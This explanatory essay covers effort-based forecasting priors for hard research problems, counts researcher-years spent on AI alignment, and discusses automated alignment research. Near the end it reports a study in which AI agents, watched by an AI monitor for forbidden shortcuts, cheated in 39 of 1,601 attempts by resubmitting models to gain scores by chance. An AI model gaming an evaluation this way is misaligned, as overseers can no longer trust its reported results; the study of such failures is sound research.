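Growth reduces the number of approaches a field explores only if the share of researchers pursuing their own approach falls by a larger factor than the field grows. If 10% of a field of 100 people pursue an approach of their own, there are ten approaches. If the field grows to 1,000 people and the share drops to 1%, there are still ten. Pressure to conform could have an effect larger than this, especially if newcomers distract the people who already had their own approaches, but anecdotes about companies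 aren't enough to establish that it does. Both sides accept that a field's organisation affects how many people it can usefully absorb, so funders and senior researchers can partly change λ.

### What a constant hazard can't tell us

Hisano and Sornette studied mathematical conjectures and could not reject the hypothesis that the chance of a solution stays constant at 1% a year, even though the number of mathematicians kept growing. This could mean that solving conjectures is more parallel than serial, so a long wait mostly reflects how little work people have done on the problem.

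But fully parallel work predicts a constant hazard only if dilution kept the effort per conjecture flat. Fully serial work predicts one either way:

| Effort per conjecture | Fully parallel work | Fully serial work |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed flat | Constant hazard | Constant hazard |
| Grew by 2% a year | Hazard grows by 2% a year | Constant hazard |

A constant hazard would be slight evidence for serial work, which is the opposite of the inference. But Hisano and Sornette's data don't establish that the hazard was constant, since they also contain hints of a rising one.

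A useful test would need a record of the effort spent on each conjecture, and that effort would also have to change for a reason unrelated to how close the conjecture was to being solved. For example, a donor might offer prizes for conjectures drawn at random.

### The 1976 fusion plan

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for fusion power, which generates energy by joining light atomic nuclei in an extremely hot gas held in place by magnets. The plan set out five levels of funding and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration power plant.

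| Level of funding | Demonstration plant | Wait from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 | 14 years |
| Accelerated | 1993 | 17 years |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 22 years |
| Moderate | 2005 | 29 years |
| Held at about the existing level | Perhaps never | – |

The planners evidently thought that more money would shorten the wait, but only up to a point. Going from moderate to maximum funding would halve it, and money beyond that would not help, because engineers had to learn from each experimental machine before they could finish designing the next.

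In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but it didn't provide the money. Funding fell during the 1980s, eventually below the lowest of the five levels, and no plant had been built by 2005.

This history doesn't show that fusion is late because governments didn't pay for it, though people often cite it that way. The plan did predict that low funding might mean no plant, and no plant was built. But the result would have been the same if the plan had been far too optimistic about the physics, and since the US never funded the faster schedules, nobody found out whether they were achievable.

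Larger budgets have not kept later fusion projects on schedule either. The partners in ITER, a huge experimental reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and expected to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 they said they expected research operations to start in 2034.

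## How does a prior in researcher-years differ from one in calendar years?

A prior in researcher-years gives more weight to years in which more people worked on the problem. The amount of extra weight depends on what counts as one trial, meaning one chance of success.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) has the fullest worked method, though it is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than alignment. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money. He asks what probability a forecaster at the end of 2020 should have given to AGI being built by the end of 2036. The forecaster may use only the amount of work and computing that has gone into AI since the field began in 1956, the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020, and the record of comparable projects. The forecaster ignores what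 current AI systems can do, so Davidson's results are a starting point that other evidence should then change.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for an observer who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. Under the resulting rule, the chance that the next trial succeeds is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

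For AGI, each calendar year counts as one trial. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed. Adding the two imaginary trials gives one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2021, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 trials from 2021 through 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

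This is too high, because the rule would have given researchers in 1956 an absurd 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance within the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

### A lower first-trial probability

Laplace's observer has no idea how long such things usually take, but we know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson puts this knowledge in by adding more imaginary failures. If the first trial should have a chance of 1/*m*, he adds one imaginary success and *m* − 1 imaginary failures. After *N* real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + *m*), and the chance of success somewhere in the next *k* trials is:

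*k* ÷ (*m* − 1 + *N* + *k*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *m* = 2. Davidson's central choice for AGI is a first-trial probability of 1/300, equivalent to starting with 299 imaginary failures. After 64 years of failure, the probability of AGI in the next 16 years is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of success within the first 299 years. If we choose this probability to match a belief about some fixed period, the length of a trial makes almost no difference to the predictions. For example, someone who gives AGI a 10% chance in the first 20 years needs 180 imaginary failures if a trial is a year and 2,160 if it is a month.

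With so many imaginary failures, the real ones matter little. Sixty-four years without AGI lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. So if a forecaster using this method thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036, that is mostly because they expected AGI to be very hard before anybody had tried to build it.

Davidson chose 1/300 by looking at four groups of past cases, known as reference classes:

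| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other ambitious technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Little |
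| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful efforts with a median duration of 75 years. The list leaves out failed efforts, so he discounts it heavily, and the value of 1/300 gives only a 25% chance of success within a century. The second class has perhaps two members, the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions. The third class gives a reason to avoid a high value, because a high value applied to every ambitious technology would predict far more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. The value for conjectures comes from the AI Impacts survival curve. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

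### Counting percentage increases in effort

Davidson rejects the obvious way to put researcher-years into this formula, which is to treat each one as a trial, because it makes the forecast far too confident about timing. Suppose a problem has an even chance of needing fewer than 100,000 researcher-years. The formula then gives a 20% chance that it needs fewer than 25,000 and an 80% chance that it needs fewer than 400,000. If the total grows by 11% a year, it rises from 25,000 to 400,000 in only 27 years, so 60% of the probability falls within that period. Someone who has little idea how hard the problem is shouldn't be that sure when it will be solved.

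He prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000, although that takes a hundred times as much work. Doubling the total always takes about 70 trials.

Two assumptions lead to this definition. The first is Jones's research equation, here in the form d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L* × *A*^φ, with φ below 1. *A* is the level of AI technology and *L* is the number of AI researchers. The second assumption is that every 1% increase in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The derivation is short:

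1. Divide both sides of the equation by *A*^φ and add up over time. The right-hand side becomes δ × *R*, where *R* is the total researcher-years so far.
2. The left-hand side becomes *A*^(1−φ) ÷ (1 − φ), so *A* is proportional to *R* raised to the power 1/(1 − φ).
3. A 1% increase in *R* therefore always raises *A* by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, the power is 2, and 1% more research gives 2.01% more technology.
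4. By the second assumption, every 1% increase in *R* then has the same chance of producing AGI.

Jones's comparison of research effort with economic growth supports the first assumption. The second is a judgement. One could assume instead that every equal *amount* of progress has the same chance, which with φ = 0 is equivalent to counting single researcher-years. Davidson gives two reasons against this alternative. It implies that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent with each further 1% of progress, and his impression is that they don't. He also thinks it fails to reflect how uncertain we are about the total work required. This second reason is about what a sensible forecast should look like, and someone with firmer views about the difficulty of a problem could reasonably reject it.

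### From 4% to 8%

The new kind of trial needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson derives it from the calendar-year value rather than from records of how many researcher-years past projects took. He reasons that 1/300 a year already assumes a research field growing at an ordinary rate, so if AI research had grown at that rate, counting research effort instead of calendar years shouldn't change the forecast. He sets the ordinary rate at 4.3% a year, Bloom and colleagues' figure for the growth of US research effort.

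So a year in which the total grows by 4.3% counts as one ordinary year. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson explains the conversion with round numbers. One trial occurs each year at 4% growth, two at 8%, and half a trial at 2%.

His preferred estimate for AI is growth of 11% a year. Because growth compounds, the exact ratio is ln(1.11) ÷ ln(1.043), so each year counts as about 2.5 years. The 64 years of failure become 160, and the 16 years to come become 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40 ÷ (299 + 200), or about 8%.

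The table shows his results for other inputs. The last column assumes that ordinary growth is 8.6% a year, the top of the range that Bloom and colleagues found for individual fields.

| First-trial probability | Calendar years | AI grows 7% a year | AI grows 11% | AI grows 21% | AI grows 11%, ordinary growth 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 11% | 13% | 16% | 10% |
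| 1/300 | 4.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 11% | 5.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.8% |

Fast growth raises the probability less than one might expect, because it increases the number of past failures as well as future chances. With steady growth, however fast, the probability can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, the same as under Laplace's rule.

The 11% may well be too high, because it is the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years, and the number of papers tends to grow faster than the number of people writing them. Davidson's other sources range from 3% to 21%. The 4.3% measures research effort, but across all US research, where large, slow-growing fields count for more than small ones. He acknowledges that a typical single field may grow faster. If AI research grew by 7% a year and ordinary growth is 8.6%, his method gives 3.6%, below the calendar-year result. The doubling from 4%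 to 8% therefore depends on two growth rates that nobody has measured well.

Davidson also bases trials on the computing that goes into the largest AI system, and gets 15%. His overall estimate mixes all three kinds of trial and gives some weight to AGI being impossible. It also comes to 8%, by coincidence.

### Steady growth at the ordinary rate changes nothing

If a field's total effort has always grown at the ordinary rate and continues to do so, a prior in researcher-years gives the same forecast as one in calendar years. This is true even if the field has 50 times as many people as when it began, because the calendar-year prior already accounts for ordinary growth. Counting effort changes the forecast only if growth is unusually fast or slow, or if its rate changes.

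Suppose the total grew by 4.3% a year for 64 years and the first-trial probability is 1/300. The table shows how the chance of success in the next 16 years depends on what happens to the workforce.

| Workforce over the next 16 years | Total effort grows by a factor of | Equivalent ordinary years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 1.7 | 12 | 3.3% |
| Continues to grow by 4.3% a year | 2.0 | 16 | 4.2% |
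| Grows by 11% a year | 2.7 | 24 | 6.2% |
| Jumps tenfold at once, then grows by 4.3% a year | 10.6 | 56 | 13% |

A tenfold jump in the workforce only triples the chance, because on these assumptions ten times the work amounts to far fewer than ten times the trials. Faster growth also takes time to have its full effect, as the third row shows. The chance is 8% for a field that has always grown by 11% a year, but 6.2% for one that has only just started to grow that fast, because its new recruits add to a total of past work that is already large compared with one year's work.

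Davidson says his results don't change if researchers get in each other's way (λ below 1 in the research equation). Crowding slows AI research and the ordinary field in the same proportion, and his results depend only on the ratio between them. This is true for steady growth but not for a sudden jump. With λ = 0.5, the 13% in the last row falls to just under 10%.

The two priors differ most in the very long run, because no field can grow exponentially forever. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. After that, each 1% increase in total researcher-years takes longer than the last. The calendar-year prior gives a 3% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years, while the researcher-year prior gives 51%.

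### Gott's rule in researcher-years

We can also apply Gott's rule to the work a problem has received instead of its age. If people have put *E* researcher-years into a problem without solving it, the chance that they solve it while the total grows from *E* to *E*′ is:

1 − *E*/*E*′

The rule assumes that the work done so far is equally likely to be any fraction of the work the problem needs. Doubling the work done so far then gives a 50% chance of a solution, and increasing it tenfold gives 90%. The formula doesn't require a first-trial probability, reference classes or growth rates. Davidson covers the same formula as a special case of the Pareto distribution, which Laplace's rule becomes when the trials are very short.

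If total effort grows at a steady rate, this rule gives the same chance of success every year, however long people have been failing. The chance is about 4% a year at 4.3% growth and about 10% at 11% growth. Davidson objects to counting single researcher-years because a forecaster would be just as hopeful about the next year after a thousand years of growing, fruitless effort. For AGI, 16 years of 11% growth would multiply total effort by 5.3 and give an 81% chance of success by 2036, ten times Davidson's own figure.

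The history of conjectures doesn't fit such optimism very well. If the work on each conjecture had grown by 4% a year, this rule would predict a half-life of about 17 years, while the two lists of conjectures suggest 69 and 117 years. The rule would match Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year only if the work on a typical conjecture had grown by just 1% a year. Dilution could have kept growth that low, but nobody has the data to check.

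Davidson thinks rules of this kind make sense only if we have no other reason to expect something to last. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much more than another month, because most buildings do. Similarly, two researcher-years of failure on a problem don't justify expecting an even chance of success in the next two if comparable problems took hundreds. Once a problem has taken far more work than anyone expected, though, the original expectation matters less, so the objection is much weaker.

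### A total spread evenly over orders of magnitude

A third option is to decide on the largest total that the problem could plausibly need, *U*, and treat every order of magnitude up to that limit as equally likely. A solution between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years is then as likely as one between 10,000 and 100,000. If the problem is still open after *E* researcher-years, the chance of solving it by *E*′ is:

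log(*E*′/*E*) ÷ log(*U*/*E*)

The lower end of the range drops out, since failure has already ruled out everything below *E*.

Davidson uses a prior of this kind for computation. He assumes that developing AGI takes at least 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly what he estimates a human brain does in two weeks. He also assumes an 80% chance that 10⁴¹ would be enough, which is an estimate of the operations performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution.

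Each of the 20 orders of magnitude in between gets 4%. By 2020 the largest AI system had used up 2.7 of them without producing AGI, so each remaining one gets about 4.5%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 15% if the largest system that year uses another 3.3 orders of magnitude, and 28% if it uses another 6.3.

His main formula can't represent a limit like this. If he sets it so that 90% of the probability lies between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ operations, more than half of it falls below 10²³, close to the starting point. He therefore recommends a different distribution when there is a plausible upper limit.

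Researcher-years probably have an upper limit, because the number of people is limited. According to one of his sources, 22,400 people published AI research in 2019. With steady growth of 11% a year, that implies a total of about 200,000 researcher-years by 2020. A million times that would be 200 billion researcher-years, equivalent to everyone now alive doing AI research full-time for 25 years.

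With Davidson's central inputs, the researcher-year prior gives a 58% chance that AGI needs more than this total. That seems far too pessimistic, unless we read it as including the possibility that AGI is impossible. Ruling out such totals would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to about 19%.

### The three priors on one problem

Suppose a mathematical problem has received 1,000 researcher-years of work, a total that has grown by 4.3% a year for 50 years. The even spread has an upper limit of a million researcher-years, and Davidson's method uses a first-trial probability of 1/170, his value for conjectures.

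| Total researcher-years reaches | Years from now at 4.3% growth | Gott's rule in effort | Even spread up to 1 million | Davidson's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 2 | 9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 50% | 10% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 55 | 90% | 33% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 109 | 99% | 67% | 33% |

All three use the same record of effort and failure, yet the chance of a solution by the time the total doubles ranges from 7% to 50%. The chance also depends on the inputs. The even spread gives 30% for a doubling with an upper limit of 10,000 researcher-years and 5% with a limit of a billion. Davidson's method gives 14% with a first-trial probability of 1/50 and 1.5% with 1/1,000.

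Davidson argues that a different mathematical form would change his result for AGI by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same beliefs about how hard the problem was at the start and how much to learn from failure. Gott's rule doesn't meet that condition because it has no input for a belief about difficulty. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from what each prior assumes about how much work such problems need, and we can't learn that from the record of failure on this one problem.

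The 50% is hard to defend for a typical research problem, since we nearly always know something about how long similar problems took. The choice between the other two depends on whether a forecaster finds it easier to name an upper limit or a first-trial probability.

### Objections and replies

The first-trial probability is the easiest part to criticize, because it largely determines the answer and no data settle its value. Davidson accepts this. He prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, but thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

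He has an argument against very high first-trial probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures up to 2020 would raise that to 67%, which seems far too large a change. With 1/300, it would rise only to 23%. There is no similar argument against low values, so for those he relies on the record of successful research fields.

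The choice of reference classes is subjective too. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of the method, counts them among its most important parts and notes that choosing different ones would make a big difference to the conclusions. Davidson's reviewers suggested several others:

- ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold
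- hard business problems
- the time between the first idea for a technology and a working version, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers
- the gradual automation of jobs
- the growth of the world economy past some milestone

Davidson replies that he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would imply. He describes all his arguments from reference classes as fairly weak, but thinks several weak arguments are better than none. He would like to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities are about right.

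Another objection is that research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957, because so much had to come first. Davidson discusses this in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He also tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%. This makes AGI much less likely in the early years and shifts that probability to later ones, so the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two requirements and 6.9% with a hundred.

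This reply works only if we have no idea how many requirements remain. Suppose we start each requirement with Laplace's 50% and know that three independent ones are still unmet after 64 years. Each then has a 20% chance of being met by 2036, so the chance of meeting all three by then is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

A calendar-year estimate can depend heavily on its starting date. Someone could argue that people have tried to automate their work since at least 5000 BC. Counting every year since then as a failed trial cuts the estimate from 4.2% to 0.2%. Davidson answers that ancient years should count for less, and one of his corrections weights each year by the world's population. The 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 168 trials, and the estimate is 2.9%. Weighting by population is a crude way to count effort, and it changes the estimate much more here than his researcher-year trials do for the period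 since 1956.

Critics might also worry that the method would give a non-negligible probability to anything, including the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that such a goal would get a much lower first-trial probability and an earlier starting date, because no serious field pursues it and people failed at it for centuries. It should also get a much higher initial probability of being impossible. These replies seem reasonable, but they make the forecast depend even more on the forecaster's judgement.

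The method also ignores any evidence of how close researchers are to success. Some people consider this the most important evidence, and Davidson agrees that it should change the forecast. For example, if we could tell in 2020 that AGI wouldn't arrive before the end of 2025, his overall probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

A further weakness, which matters more for hard problems in general, is that one of Davidson's priors counts researcher-years but takes its first-trial probability entirely from cases measured in calendar years. If some of those cases took a century because hardly anyone worked on them, the prior will give too low a probability of success for a field with many researchers. As future research, he suggests finding out how much effort other ambitious goals took and estimating the first-trial probability from that. Totals like those for seL4 and the classification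 of finite simple groups would be a start, but the estimate would also need the researcher-years that people spent on problems they never solved.

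## How many researcher-years have gone into AI alignment?

To use an effort-based prior for AI alignment, we need to know how much work people have already done. By the end of 2026, researchers at organisations known for this work will have put in about 3,400 researcher-years. A broader definition roughly doubles that. Work by AI systems could add almost nothing, or several times as much as people have done, depending on how we convert it into researcher-years.

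### Counting the researchers

No statistical office counts alignment researchers. The most detailed figures come from an analyst who tried to list every organisation that works on AI safety, a slightly wider field than alignment. The analyst looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then guessed its number of full-time equivalents (FTE).

In 2022 this gave about 300 FTE in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 it gave about 600 and 500. We only need the technical figures here, since people who work on policy aren't trying to solve the alignment problem itself.

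The analyst has already corrected the 2025 list from 620 technical FTE to 604, because one organisation appeared twice. Some readers thought the entries for their own organisations were too low. For example, they put the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley at about 18 FTE instead of 10.

The list also leaves out many people. It covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses academics who study the same questions under another name. Readers pointed out that several Chinese groups were also missing. A researcher who splits the week evenly between alignment and ordinary AI research usually doesn't appear either.

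Sources agree less about the earlier figure. Another estimate for 2022 was about 150 people, and one writer who accepted 300 thought that number was generous. *Safety Research & Resources*, a web page of statistics about the field, cites a much higher estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks. That estimate includes people at the large AI companies and in universities, and it is a headcount, so it isn't directly comparable with 600 FTE.

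### From a count to a total

Calculating researcher-years requires the size of the field in every year, but the list contains only founding dates and current sizes. In 2022 the analyst assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew linearly to its current size. In 2025 they assumed that each had always been its current size. Google DeepMind dates from 2010 and has 30 people on the list, so it contributes one researcher-year for 2010 under the 2022 assumption and 30 under the 2025 assumption.

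The table applies both assumptions to the first published list, with the duplicate removed.

| Year | Always at current size | Growing from one person | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30, as someone in the field at the time remembers it |
| 2019 | 134 | 65 | About 110 people published relevant research that year |
| 2022 | 396 | 158 | 300 in the analyst's count, 150 in another estimate |
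| 2025 | 614 | 614 | – |
| Total, 2010 to 2025 | 3,400 | 1,900 | – |

The assumption of a small start fits the recollection of 2015 better. The analyst's own count of 300 for 2022 is close to the midpoint between the two columns. The midpoint of the totals, about 2,600 researcher-years, is therefore a reasonable estimate of the work done up to the end of 2025. More than half of that work was done after the start of 2023 under either assumption.

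Nobody appears to have repeated the count in 2026. The analyst's fitted curve has technical FTE growing by 21% a year, which would add about 740 researcher-years for 2026 and bring the total to 3,400, with a range of 2,600 to 4,100. The growth rate may be wrong, since the analyst's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, about 20% below the actual count. But a 20% error in the 2026 figure would change the total by only about 150 researcher-years.

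As a quick check, if 600 people work in the field today and their number has always grown by 21% a year, the steady-growth formula gives a total of 600 ÷ ln(1.21), or about 3,100 researcher-years by 2025. This isn't independent evidence for the higher column, because the analyst fitted the 21% to a series that already assumed each organisation's size was constant. If organisations started small, the field grew faster and the total is lower.

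About a fifth of the people on the 2025 list test models for dangerous behaviour, work on AI security or make forecasts, which isn't alignment work in a narrow sense. Leaving these people out would lower the total by only about 400 researcher-years, because most of their organisations are recent.

The total also covers different lines of research. About 120 people on the list work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Only eight work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Organisations working on agent foundations account for 140 to 190 researcher-years since 2010, far less than the 750 estimated for P versus NP. If alignment depends on a theory of this kind, only a small share of the 3,400 researcher-years has gone towards developing it.

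### How much is missing?

One reader noticed that the analyst keeps revising the counts for past years upwards. The count of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. If the analyst keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, the latest count is probably also too low, perhaps by 50% to 100%. The analyst replied that some of the increase came from switching to constant sizes, so the true gap may be smaller.

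The estimate of several thousand people suggests a bigger gap. If it means 3,000 people who each spend half their time on technical work, they amount to 1,500 FTE, or 2.5 times the analyst's figure. Multiplying the total for all years by 1.5 to 2.5 gives 5,100 to 8,500 researcher-years. This assumes that past counts missed the same proportion of people as current ones, which nobody has checked.

### Do other AI researchers contribute?

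A more radical argument from 2020 is that academics who never think about alignment may contribute as much to it as the people who work on it full-time. By a rough estimate, between 84,000 and 103,000 academics were then working on AI, compared with perhaps a hundred in AI safety. Even if only a small part of the academics' work helps, the total could be large.

Some research clearly serves both purposes. For example, a house-cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing dust may throw away dusty valuables or rip open a sofa to get at the dust inside. Nobody can sell such a robot until somebody finds a better way to tell it what people want, so companies have a reason to work on a small version of the alignment problem. Research on making models robust to unusual inputs has similar commercial value.

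The argument estimates the relevant share of academic work in three steps:

1. Take the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable. Multiply it by the fraction of this research that also makes current systems safer.
2. Add the share of AI research that aims directly at making current systems safer.
3. Multiply the sum by the fraction of work on current safety that will also help with much more advanced systems.

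As a made-up but plausible example, suppose that 95% of AI research is about capabilities, and 5% of that research also helps current safety. Another 2% of AI research is directly about current safety, and a fifth of the work that helps current safety carries over to advanced systems. Then the share of AI research relevant to the safety of advanced systems is (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.02) × 0.2, or 1.35%. If 90,000 academics spent 40% of their time on AI research in 2020, they did about 490 researcher-years of relevant work that year. With growth of 11% a year, the total from 2010 to 2026 is about 7,600.

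An hour of this work is presumably worth less than an hour of research aimed at alignment, so the original argument discounted it by 80%. Critics thought that discount was too small. One alignment researcher estimated that people explicitly working on AI safety had done about 70% of the useful work, which implies a discount of roughly 90% on the figures above. Another commenter could imagine losing anywhere from 10% to 98% of the value if researchers don't have the long-term problem in mind.

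| Discount on academic work | Equivalent researcher-years | Total with the 3,400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,600 | 11,000 |
| 80% | 1,500 | 4,900 |
| 90% | 760 | 4,200 |
| 98% | 150 | 3,600 |

The starting figure of about 90,000 academics is also uncertain. Davidson's source found only 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019, and using that number instead would cut the figures in the middle column to about a quarter of their size.

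The critics mainly object that some parts of alignment need focused attention, and that people working on something else will rarely solve them by accident. Research on explaining AI decisions is a possible example. It has grown enormously, but one person who works with medical AI thinks over 90% of it does little to show how models work. Much of it aims instead to make users trust a system.

Neighbouring research helps with almost any hard problem, so a forecaster who counts it for alignment should also count it for the comparison cases. The estimate of 5 to 9 researcher-years for Wiles's proof, for example, excludes the earlier number theory he relied on. Comparing a broad total for alignment with narrow totals for other problems would make alignment look harder than it is.

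The narrow total is therefore the better one to compare with figures like those for seL4 or the Kepler conjecture. For other purposes, a broad total of about 7,000 researcher-years seems reasonable, with a range of 5,000 to 11,000. We can't simply add the academic work to the correction for missing people, because that would count some academics twice.

### Thousands of years of work in a week?

All these figures exclude work by AI systems, which some researchers expect to do most of the research in future. In 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, hoped for automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". Even at 1,000 researcher-years a week, these systems would match the narrow total in less than a month.

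Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how hard this would be. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets faster by a factor of at most:

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

Automating half the work can speed up research by at most a factor of two, and automating 90% by at most a factor of ten. Doing a thousand years of work in a week means working 52,000 times as fast as one person, so a single researcher would have to hand over 99.998% of the job to AI. If 600 researchers shared the remaining work, each would need to be only 87 times as productive, but AI would still have to do about 99% of the job.

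Checking results may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. Suppose a paper takes a person 100 hours to write and one hour to check, and AI can write it instantly. People can then complete at most about 100 times as many papers as before. If each paper takes ten hours to check, the limit is about ten times as many.

Anthropic already has this problem in software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

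Leike's plan also seems circular, because people need to align the automated researcher before they can trust its work on alignment. The usual answer is to start with a fairly weak system that current methods can control, use it to help find better methods, use those to control a stronger system, and repeat. This works only if aligning a useful researcher is easier than aligning the much more capable systems that come later. If it isn't, an automated researcher could produce thousands of researcher-years of work that nobody can safely rely on.

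### An experiment with ten alignment failures

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had beaten human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. Leike, now at Anthropic, was a co-author.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended this to ten common failures. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

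1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
2. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. An evaluator tested the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly fallen.
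5. The result went onto a shared leaderboard, and the agent tried again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of this gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

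The comparison favours the agents because they could repeatedly test and improve their ideas, which the researchers could not do. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and say the comparison is not a direct one. They add that researchers at the leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentives to develop stronger ideas.

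For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the six researchers closed 20% on average, an especially large difference. But according to Anthropic, Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for 60 hours, although production training must also address problems that these tests don't measure.

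The study's main limitation is that it covers only failures that people already know how to measure, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose them. A benchmark can show whether a model has stopped deceiving people in a set of test conversations, but none exists for checking whether a new theory of alignment is right. Some failures may also be too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a test.

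### Converting agent-hours into researcher-years

Even for one experiment with good records, different conversions give very different answers.

| How we convert the agents' work | Researcher-years |
|---|---|
| By cost, at $4 for an agent-hour and $150 for a researcher's hour | 0.04 |
| Hour for hour, with 1,700 hours in a working year | 1.4 |
| By methods tried, if a person needs eight hours for each | 7.5 |

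The first two rows assume that all five agents ran for the full 48 hours on each failure, for a total of 2,400 agent-hours. The cost covers only running the agents, not the chips they used to train the small models.

The comparison with people partly supports the hour-for-hour rate. Five agents worked for 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours in total, and the researchers spent up to 34 hours on the ideas for an average failure. So the agents took about as many hours to beat the best human idea as all the researchers had spent on that failure. The agents had advantages, though, so an agent-hour may have been worth less than a human hour even here.

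Counting the methods overstates the work because many were variations of the same idea. For the tendency to give in to users, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same published technique, and for power seeking, 95% belonged to one family of methods. People might have converged too, but 200 versions of one idea would still not count as 200 independent attempts.

Some agent-hours also produced nothing useful. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance.

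No fixed exchange rate between agent-hours and human hours could work for all kinds of research. Agents are fast and cheap when a task is well defined and a computer can score the answer. They do much worse when someone has to decide what is worth studying, and Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that large gaps persist in Claude's judgement when it chooses goals. An agent-hour might therefore be worth a human hour when spent tuning a training method, but nothing when spent on an unsolved conceptual question. The rate will also change with each new model, so agent-hours from 2024 and 2026 aren't interchangeable.

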